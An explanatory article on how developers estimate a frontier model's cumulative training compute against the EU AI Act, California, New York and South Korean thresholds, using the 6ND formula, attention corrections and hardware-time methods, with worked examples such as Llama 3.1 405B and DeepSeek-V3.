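# Estimating a frontier model's cumulative training compute before training is finished

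## Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The largest models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Legislators in the European Union, South Korea and several American states now use this count to decide which models carry extra legal duties, partly because a company can work it out before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

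Some of those duties begin during training, so the developer needs to estimate the model's cumulative training compute before training is finished. Cumulative training compute is the total number of operations, across every stage, that a given rule counts toward the model.

### What the operations are

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers that start out more or less random and that training adjusts. Large models have billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. The model processes its training data, mostly text, in units called tokens, which are often fragments of words.

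In the forward pass of each training step, the computer runs a batch of tokens through the parameters and predicts the next token at every position in the text. In the backward pass, it uses the errors in those predictions to calculate which direction of change in each parameter would have made them smaller. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction and takes the next batch. Nearly all the arithmetic in both passes is matrix multiplication, and the sizes of the matrices determine the number of operations, so an engineer who knows the model's design can estimate the compute for a step quite closely. Total compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for regulating by compute, since it combines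 model size and data size in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Guidelines also acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

Developers train models in stages. Pre-training is the large first run on broad data, which gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training shifts the parameters toward the answers that scored well. Post-training used to account for a negligible share of total compute, but for some recent models it no longer does, which is one reason a figure for pre-training alone can be misleading.

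Models are trained on clusters of accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) that do many multiplications at once. A frontier run, one at the scale of the most advanced models, uses tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures the rate of computation, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Manufacturers rate chips in FLOP/s, but the legal thresholds are set in FLOP.

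Training compute is the rate of computation multiplied by time. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a realistic speed for the chips used to train many models in 2024 and 2025, performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, which is about a month for 10,000 chips or three days for 100,000. Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as long on the same cluster.

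People often confuse total operations with operations per second, partly because "FLOPS" can mean either. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, spelled out FLOP as operations per second when it reported on the Commission's guidelines. If the EU's 10^25 threshold were a rate, it would describe a data centre with about ten billion current accelerators.

### The two European lines

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has special rules for general-purpose AI models, those that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Act sets no compute threshold for this category, but in its July 2025 guidelines the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. A recital of the Act gives one billion parameters as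 a marker of generality, and the Commission says that training a model of that size on a lot of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does count if it turns out to be broadly capable. The Commission changed the value after a public consultation, having decided that several models below 10^23 FLOP on its earlier reference list were research projects by academic and non-profit groups and did not represent what the Act should cover. If a model exceeds the threshold and is in fact general-purpose, its provider (the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market under its own name) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content,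 according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The second threshold is in the Act itself, in Article 51(2). A general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a model with these capabilities is classified as having systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure.

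A provider can contest this presumption in its notification by arguing that the model, despite its compute, does not match the most advanced models, but the provider carries the burden of proof. Existing or planned safety measures do not help its case, because the European Commission regards a model with mitigations as still posing the risk they address. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other criteria. Exceeding the threshold therefore requires the provider to notify the Commission and to prove any claim that the presumption is wrong, but the legal classification ultimately depends on the model's capability or impact.

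Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A wrong compute estimate can therefore be expensive.

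### Whether the European figures have moved

The 10^25 threshold is one of the few parts of the Act that the European Commission can change without the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the Commission's help pages. It would do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have at least three months to block. A developer would therefore get some warning, though less than the length of many training runs.

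Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use this power to update the threshold, that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. A review of the threshold was nonetheless among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on press reports of an internal note. The Act's own definitions support the critics. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that rises every year, while the threshold stays at 10^25. The longer it stays there, the more models it will cover that are far from the frontier.

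The Act's first substantive amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, continue as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Anyone planning a run should still check the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the consolidated law in which the Commission marks the passages the Omnibus changed.

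On 18 July 2025, the European Commission approved the content of a draft of the guidelines, which it posted as *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It formally adopted them in November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a University of Trento summary that gives the same two figures. At the end of July 2026, the law firm note Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed 10^23 as the current indicative threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

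### The laws set at 10^26

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. The law also covers developers who have started a training run and intend to use that much compute. Covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release the model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

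New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same 10^26 figure. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also had a test based on a developer's spending on compute, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's, including its revenue test. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the 10^26 figure. Because such bills can change even after the legislature passes them, a developer should take the exact definitions, duties and starting dates from the enacted text, not from summaries of earlier drafts.

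South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. The Act leaves the training compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds further criteria. An operator that meets the threshold and these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life cycle and maintain a system for responding to safety incidents.

These texts also differ in which operations they count, so a single training run can have one total for Brussels and another for Sacramento.

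### Where known models stand

Developers publish few compute figures. OpenAI gave one for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld the size, hardware and training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, and most of its competitors have also withheld these details for their leading models. Most public figures for those models are therefore outside estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models and infers their compute from what is known about their size, data, hardware and cost. The table compares the training compute of a few well-known models with the legal thresholds.

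| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or legal line | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU: indicative line for general-purpose models | Commission guidelines |
| 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI's paper on the model |
| about 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Arithmetic from the size and token count that DeepSeek published |
| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk | AI Act, Article 51(2) |
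| about 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta's paper on the model |
| 10^26 | California, New York, Illinois, South Korea | State laws; Korean decree |
| about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) | Epoch AI's estimate |

Epoch AI's training compute estimate for xAI's Grok 4 was the largest it had published by September 2025. The estimate is fifty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and five times the American threshold. It is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to the size of today's largest training runs, though they are unlikely to be smaller.

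The lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers far more models. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest openly available models when it appeared, yet the table puts its training compute well under 10^25, because it uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token. Training compute can therefore be a poor guide to capability, and a developer with an efficient design may have a very competitive model that the legal presumption doesn't cover.

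### Runs planned near a line

For a training run on the scale of Grok 4, a rough estimate is enough under the AI Act, because the developer could be wrong by a factor of ten and the total would still be over 10^25 FLOP. Precision starts to matter when the planned compute is close to a threshold.

Suppose a developer trusts its estimate E to within a fraction e, so that the true total lies between E(1 − e) and E(1 + e). The developer can tell which side of the threshold T the total falls on only if that whole range is on one side, so E must be below T/(1 + e) or above T/(1 − e). With an error of 30 percent and a threshold of 10^25, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 is inconclusive. Reducing the error to 10 percent narrows the inconclusive range to between about 9.1 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25.

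The companies most likely to be in that range are those just behind the leaders and any that deliberately size a run to stay under the threshold. A developer that plans pre-training at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP leaves only about 5 percent of the threshold for everything else that counts, and a modest round of reinforcement learning can use that up. For this reason, the European Commission expects a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during and after training.

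The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A provider that estimates too high may send the Commission an unnecessary notification, which is due within two weeks. One that estimates too low may fail to notify the Commission, which can then designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if nobody at the company had noticed. When a provider argues that its model is over the threshold but not among the most advanced, the Commission takes into account how far over it is. A provider whose model is at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore in a better position to argue this than one whose model is at 4 × 10^25, provided that it can show its figure is right.

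## Counting operations from model size and token count

An architecture-based estimate of training compute requires no information about the hardware, only the model's parameter count, N, and the number of tokens that training will process, D. For an ordinary language model, 6 × N × D comes within a few percent of the total. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, once it has designed the model and planned the amount of data.

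### Where the factor of six comes from

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by matrices of parameters. The computer multiplies every parameter by one number from the list and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token.

The backward pass takes two multiplications of the same size for every matrix. One works out how the prediction error depends on each parameter. The other works out how the error depends on the numbers that entered the layer, because the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. Each costs two operations per parameter per token, so the backward pass costs 4N and both passes together cost 6N. Over D tokens:

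C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how language models improve with size, data and compute. The European Commission cites the paper for the version in its guidelines, 6PD.

Adjusting the parameters also takes arithmetic, but this happens once per batch rather than once per token. With 16 million tokens in a batch, the forward and backward passes take about 100 million operations per parameter, and the adjustment adds perhaps 20.

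Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports the same training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

### Counting the parameters

Readers can check the 405 billion parameter count from the model's design. The model represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers (its width) and has 126 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which uses information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

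| Part of the model | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: queries and output | 2 × (16,384 × 16,384) | 0.54 billion per layer |
| Attention: keys and values | 2 × (16,384 × 1,024) | 0.03 billion per layer |
| Feed-forward | 3 × (16,384 × 53,248) | 2.62 billion per layer |
| All 126 layers | | 401.6 billion |
| Input embedding | 128,000 × 16,384 | 2.1 billion |
| Output matrix | 128,000 × 16,384 | 2.1 billion |
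| Total | | 405.8 billion |

The input embedding is a lookup table with one row for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Looking up a row requires no multiplication, so these parameters add almost no compute. The output matrix, which turns the final layer's result into a score for every possible next token, requires the usual six operations per parameter per token. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of the parameter count N, while DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters. Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced part of the disagreement between the two studies to this choice.

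Including or leaving out the vocabulary matrices changes the operation count for Llama 3.1 405B by at most 1 percent. The effect is much larger in small models, where the vocabulary takes up a large share of the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that leaving out the output matrix removes 93.5 percent of the count for a model with five million parameters and 8.4 percent for one with 900 million. A developer that tests its counting software on a small model should expect mismatches that will disappear at full scale.

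In a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters. Each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks ("experts"), and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. The other experts add no operations for that token, so N includes only the parameters that every token uses, plus those in the experts that a single token is sent to.

Counting a model's total parameters instead of its active ones can put it on the wrong side of a legal threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines define the formula's parameter count as the total, but they offer the formula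 only for "some dense large language models", meaning models that use every parameter for every token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, states that only active parameters count. It also excludes weights that the developer has set to zero so that the chip can skip them.

Developers often train one part of a model and freeze the rest, which also changes the figure of six operations per parameter per token. A frozen parameter still takes two operations in the forward pass, but its own gradient isn't needed, which saves two of the four in the backward pass. The other two are needed only if a part of the model nearer the input is being trained, because the error then has to be passed back through the frozen parameters. Each frozen parameter therefore takes four operations per token in that case and two otherwise.

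*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes speech experiments in which Meta trained a speech encoder and an adapter that feed into the language model, while keeping the language model unchanged. Every update to the encoder required a backward calculation through the whole language model, so the language model used 4N operations per token instead of 6N. The same count applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by freezing it and training small matrices added throughout its layers.

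### Counting the tokens

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. One of the Commission's reference models, Model G, has 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens. Its developer trained it on that dataset 164 times, so the Commission sets D at about 10 trillion tokens and gets 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using only the dataset's size would have given about 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the indicative threshold for general-purpose models.

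The number of tokens also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so the same English text yields about 20 percent fewer tokens. A developer that knows its dataset's size only in characters or bytes should convert it to tokens using the tokenizer it will train with.

Images and sound need a separate line in the calculation. A typical image model uses an encoder to cut each picture into small patches, process them as tokens, and merge neighbouring ones before passing them to the language model. Suppose an encoder with one billion parameters processes 1,000 patches and passes 250 merged tokens to a language model with 100 billion parameters. The encoder uses 6 × 10^12 FLOP and the language model 1.5 × 10^14. Entering 1,000 tokens for the language model would overstate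 the compute for the picture almost fourfold.

Some designs don't fit the formula. Convolutional networks, an older type of image model, apply the same parameters at every position in the image, so the compute they need depends on image size as well as on N. For these, the Commission's guidelines give a more general rule, which is to multiply the number of passes by the number of operations in a full pass.

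### The attention term

6ND covers only the arithmetic that involves parameters. Attention also multiplies token representations by each other, which takes more compute as the text gets longer.

In each layer the program compares a token with every token before it, then forms a weighted sum of what it finds there. For a model of width d, each of these two steps takes about 2d operations per earlier token, or 4d together. In a sequence of n tokens, a token has n/2 others before it on average, which gives 2nd operations per layer. With L layers the forward pass costs

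2N + 2Lnd FLOP per token.

This is the expression that Kaplan and colleagues give. The backward pass doubles both terms alike, so attention raises the total by the fraction Lnd/N. In a transformer of the standard shape, N is about 12Ld², and the fraction simplifies to n/(12d):

C ≈ 6ND × (1 + n/(12d))

Kaplan and colleagues dropped the correction because the models they studied were far wider than a twelfth of their context, which was 1,024 tokens for most runs. Dropping it has since become normal practice, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses plain 6ND even though it studies Llama 2 models with extended context windows. The table shows the size of the correction at the widths of the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models.

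| Context length (tokens) | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 | Width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 32,768 | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 131,072 | 267% | 133% | 67% |

These percentages assume the standard shape, so for a real design it is safer to calculate Lnd/N directly, using the active parameter count for N and the combined width of the attention heads for d. In layers that limit attention to a window of recent tokens, twice the window length replaces n. Linear-attention models don't compare every token with every other, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) derives a separate operation count for each design it covers.

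Published counts of the operations used for attention also differ by a factor of two. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* notes that the Chinchilla study and a 2024 DeepSeek paper count twice as many as Kaplan, probably because they include comparisons with later tokens. A language model isn't allowed to use later tokens, so efficient software skips those comparisons, while less efficient software computes them and discards the results. The Commission's annex doesn't say whether to count them, so a developer should record its choice. For sequences of 131,072 tokens and a model width of 16,384, attention adds 67 percent to the estimate if they are excluded and 133 percent if they are included.

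### The correction for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta did most of the pre-training at a context of 8,192 tokens. It waited until late in pre-training to extend the context to 131,072, using about 800 billion tokens (5 percent of the total), because the compute needed for attention grows so quickly with context length. Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count and describe the difference as about 6 percent.

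Kaplan's approximation almost reproduces their result. The correction is 4.2 percent for 95 percent of the tokens and 66.7 percent for the remaining 5 percent, which contribute nearly half of the 7.3 percent average. Applying that average brings the total to about 4.07 × 10^25 operations.

Even this is probably a little high. Meta raised the context in six stages, so some of the 800 billion tokens came in shorter sequences. It also packed several documents into one sequence and blocked attention between them. If a sequence of 131,072 tokens holds sixteen documents of equal length, each token can attend only to earlier tokens in its own 8,192-token document, and the correction falls from 67 percent to 4 percent. Pre-training compute should therefore lie between 3.8 and 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP. This range is far too narrow to matter for a model at four times the EU threshold.

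Leaving out attention could matter for a model near the threshold, and the precision needed depends on whose standard applies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent, according to its *Issue Brief* on measuring compute. Leaving out attention would have met that standard for Llama's 8,192-token phase but not for the whole run. The Commission allows an error of 30 percent of the reported estimate.

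### A slip in the Commission's guidelines

The Commission restricts 6PD to "large" models, which footnote 13 of the guidelines defines as those whose parameter count is "significantly larger" than the context length in tokens divided by twelve. For these models, according to the footnote, the context-dependent part of the compute is negligible.

Kaplan and colleagues have the same twelfth, but they compare it with the model's width. The Commission seems to have put the parameter count where the width belongs. (The footnote also refers the reader to a footnote 16 for its source, while Kaplan's paper is in footnote 14, which suggests hasty editing.)

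For sequences of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth of the length is about 10,900. Any practical language model has more parameters than that, so the condition as written rules out none of them. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model passes it by a factor of more than 700,000. But that model's width is only 4,096, and if a developer trained it entirely on sequences of this length, the real number of operations would be more than three times 6PD. The 405-billion-parameter model has a width of 16,384, which exceeds 10,900 by only half, so its width hardly meets the requirement of being "significantly larger" either.

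So far the slip has probably done little harm, since developers have done most pre-training on short sequences. It becomes a problem if a developer trains heavily on long documents or long computer code and follows the footnote literally. With a width of 8,192, the attention term pushes the true total more than 30 percent above 6PD once about 17 percent of the tokens come in sequences of 131,072 and the rest in sequences of 8,192. With a width of 16,384, the threshold is about 41 percent. A provider in that position could satisfy the footnote and still miss the Commission's margin of error. It is sensible to apply Kaplan's condition with the width, or to include the attention term every time. Erben and colleagues also recommend a more detailed formula if training moves mainly to sequences above 100,000 tokens.

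### Keeping a running count

Once training has started, D is no longer a plan. The training program knows how many tokens it has processed, and the developer can update the estimate after every step by adding

6N × (tokens in the batch) × (1 + attention correction).

A batch of 16 million tokens adds about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Under the simple formula, the model passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through pre-training. Including the attention term moves that point to 3.95 trillion tokens, about 10,000 steps earlier.

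The estimate should use the number of tokens processed rather than the number of training steps, because the number of tokens per step can change during a run. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them after 252 million tokens, and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion. Just before the second doubling, the run had used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying the number of steps by the final batch size would have given an estimate of nearly 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, wrongly placing the run above the European threshold.

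Training software increasingly does this bookkeeping itself. The trainer in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-core (*Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer*) keeps running totals of tokens and of "petaflops", which here means units of 10^15 operations, not a rate. It saves both totals in every checkpoint. If an engineer starts a new stage from a checkpoint without loading the trainer's saved state, both totals restart at zero and cover only the new stage. If the run crashes and resumes from an earlier checkpoint, the totals return to their values at that checkpoint and leave out the lost steps. Such losses are routine, since Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. A separate log that nobody resets preserves the compute from earlier stages and lost steps, whether or not it counts under a given law.

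NVIDIA's training library counts attention operations more precisely, by recording the length of each document in a packed sequence and summing the squares of those lengths. According to its documentation for *bridge.training.utils.flop_utils*, treating the whole pack as one long sequence overstates attention operations by a large factor. The parameter term includes padding, the filler tokens that bring sequences to equal length, which is reasonable because the chips process them like any other tokens. A separate calculation for image encoders multiplies the operations in the forward pass by three. This is right for an encoder in training, but it overstates the operations for a frozen encoder at the input by a factor of three.

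### What profilers leave out

A profiler adds up the operations in each part of a model as it runs. It is useful for checking a formula against the actual program, particularly when the model's design is unusual. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, includes a *Flops Profiler* that lists the parameters and estimated operations of every module for one batch. An engineer can compare that list with the architecture to check, for instance, whether the number of active parameters is right.

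The profiler covers only the forward pass, so the engineer has to multiply its count by three to get the training compute. Confusing units can also cause errors. In *Different ways of counting PyTorch model FLOPs (library compilation)*, a blog post that runs several tools on the same image model, one tool reports 14.38 billion multiply-adds. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately gives 28.76 billion FLOP for the forward pass, and including the backward pass gives 86.28 billion, close to what PyTorch's own counter reports for the full step. Using the first number as the training compute in a compliance document would understate it by a factor of six.

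Tools that identify operations by type can also miss unfamiliar ones. If a developer has written its own fast routine for attention, the tool may count nothing for it until someone supplies a formula. A tool can also overcount by including recomputation, in which the program discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again during the backward pass. Neither the Commission nor the Frontier Model Forum counts those repeated operations. *Please Report Your Compute*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a team that found profilers both undercounting and overcounting, and recommends that the makers of training software build in a consistent measure.

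A profiler works better as a check on the formula than as a replacement for it. If the two disagree by more than a few percent on a single batch, one of them contains a mistake, which the engineer can find before it is repeated over a million steps. No counter attached to one training run includes work done elsewhere, such as generating synthetic data on another cluster.

### Which inputs can still change

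Developers normally fix the number of layers, the width, the vocabulary and the number of experts per token before the run, because changing them means training a different model. They therefore know N and the number of operations per token at a given context length almost exactly on the first day.

The number of tokens is much less certain. A developer can extend a run that is going well or stop one that is not, and 6ND changes in proportion to the number of tokens. Sequence lengths can change too. Meta decided when to lengthen Llama 3's context by testing whether the model had adapted to the previous length, so it could not have known the exact schedule in advance. It also changed the data mix during training, adding recent web pages and more mathematics and non-English text. A new mix does not affect the parameter term if the token count stays the same, but longer or shorter documents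 change the attention term, and extra passes over one source increase D unless the developer removes other data.

A useful estimate made before training combines a fixed number of operations per token, a planned number of tokens, and a planned share of those tokens at each context length. During the run, the developer replaces the planned figures with logged ones for the training already done, so only the remaining training is uncertain.

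## Counting operations from hardware time and utilization

A hardware-based estimate starts from the cluster. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, by their peak speed, and by the share of that speed they actually reached:

C = N × L × H × U

In the European Commission's guidelines, N is the number of chips (not of parameters, as in 6ND), L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilization. N and L appear only as a product, so a total of chip-hours is enough.

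The guidelines apply the formula to an image generator, Model B, whose developer reported 200,000 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chips. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, the total is

200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

slightly above the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. The hours come from the developer, but the 50 percent is an assumption, and at anything below 46 percent the same model would be under the threshold. For Model H, a language model with 370,000 hours on the faster H100, the assumption matters much less. Even 20 percent would give 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

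### Clusters that grow or mix chips

If the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission lets the developer apply the formula to each period with a constant number and add up the results. Suppose a developer uses 8,000 chips for 20 days and then 16,000 for 40 days, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The two periods come to 160,000 and 640,000 chip-days, or 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP together. Using the midpoint of 12,000 chips for all 60 days would give a total 10 percent too low. It also makes sense to start a new period whenever the number format or context length changes, because these affect H or U even if the cluster stays the same.

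For a cluster with several types of chip, the guidelines define H as the average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. With two types, the true total is

L × (N₁H₁U₁ + N₂H₂U₂),

while the average peak and a single utilization figure give

L × (N₁H₁ + N₂H₂) × U.

The two expressions agree if both types run at the same utilization. If they don't, and U is the ordinary average over all chips, the second expression is too high by

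L × (H₁ − H₂) × (U₂ − U₁) × N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂).

The estimate is therefore too high when the slower chips reach a larger share of their peak, and too low when the faster ones do.

Slower chips often reach a larger share of their peak speed. NVIDIA's H20, which it designed to comply with US export rules, has about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed but similar or higher memory bandwidth, according to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), so its arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data. A hypothetical cluster has equal numbers of both chips, with peaks rounded to 1,000 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 150 for the H20 (1 TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). If the H100s run at 40 percent of peak and the H20s at 60 percent, the true average speed is 245 TFLOP/s per chip. Multiplying the average peak of 575 TFLOP/s by the average utilization of 50 percent gives 288 TFLOP/s, which is 17 percent too high.

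The error is much larger if the developer gives every chip an equal share of each batch. The H100s then finish early and wait, so each chip of either type sustains only 90 TFLOP/s, which is 60 percent of the H20's peak and 9 percent of the H100's. The averages now give 198 TFLOP/s, more than twice the true speed. Calculating each type separately and adding the totals avoids this error.

### Choosing the peak speed

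Chip makers list several peak speeds for the same chip. NVIDIA's figures for the H100, in TFLOP/s, are:

| Number format | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The sparse figures apply when two of every four weights are zero, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications, so these figures are double the dense ones. Few developers train large models this way, and the dense peak is the right one even for those that do, because skipped operations don't count toward training compute. The table lists 1,979 twice, so a spreadsheet that gives it as "peak" without a format and density leaves the dense peak uncertain by a factor of two.

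H also has to match the number format the chips use for matrix multiplications. Training programs usually mix formats and keep some sensitive steps in 32 bits, but those steps take so few operations that the estimate can ignore them. When one chip runs two jobs at once, such as training in 16 bits and generating text in 8, existing tools can't divide its utilization between them. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using the peak of the lowest-precision format and accept that the result may be too high.

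When a developer switches a run from 16-bit to 8-bit training, its utilization will usually be a lower percentage of the 8-bit peak than it was of the 16-bit peak, so the old figure would be too high. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) reports tests on the H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. In these tests, 8-bit arithmetic came close to doubling the 16-bit speed only for very large matrices, with 16,384 rows or columns. With smaller matrices, the time spent converting numbers between formats used up much of the gain.

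### Reserved hours and productive hours

Billing records show how long a developer reserved its chips, including time spent starting the program, saving checkpoints and replacing broken machines. The training log shows how long the program spent processing batches, which is always less.

L and U have to cover the same hours. If the engineers measured utilization during uninterrupted training, L should count only the productive hours. If they averaged it over the whole reservation, with interruptions counted as zero, L should count all the reserved hours. Combining reserved hours with uninterrupted utilization counts idle time as training, while combining productive hours with the reservation-wide average subtracts the interruptions twice.

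The share of training time lost to failures depends on the size of the cluster. Erben and colleagues estimate that failures about every three hours reduced the utilization of Llama 3's training by 1 percent, which works out to roughly two minutes per failure. They estimate that a cluster with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. At two minutes per failure, that cluster would lose 6 or 7 percent of its time, and at ten minutes it would lose a third.

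The chip count, N, should include only the chips working on the run, because developers keep spare machines ready and may lend part of the cluster to other jobs. Individual logs for 100,000 GPUs would be unwieldy, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the average number of participating GPUs, their average utilization and the total running time. These logs also include steps the run repeats after returning to a checkpoint.

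### Measuring utilization

The right choice for U is normally model FLOP utilization (MFU), the operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the peak speed of the hardware:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (N × H)

*EvoSkillRec* (2026), a paper on designing recommender systems, gives a careful example of measuring utilization. Training its baseline model takes 58.67 million operations per sample. Each GPU processed 8,192 samples in 107.5 milliseconds, so it ran at 4.5 TFLOP/s, or 1.43 percent of the chip's dense 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s. The researchers ran 30 warm-up steps, then timed 150 more in three groups. They used the slowest GPU's time, included data loading, and rejected the measurement if the coefficient of variation across the three groups was above 0.05.

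Such low utilization is common for this type of model, which does little arithmetic relative to the amount of data it looks up. Assuming 50 percent utilization, as in the Commission's examples, would have overstated the model's compute by a factor of 35.

Utilization is much higher for large language models. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 percent. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, and CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, reports more than 50 percent on H100-generation chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 39 or 44 percent for DeepSeek-V3, depending on how attention operations are counted.

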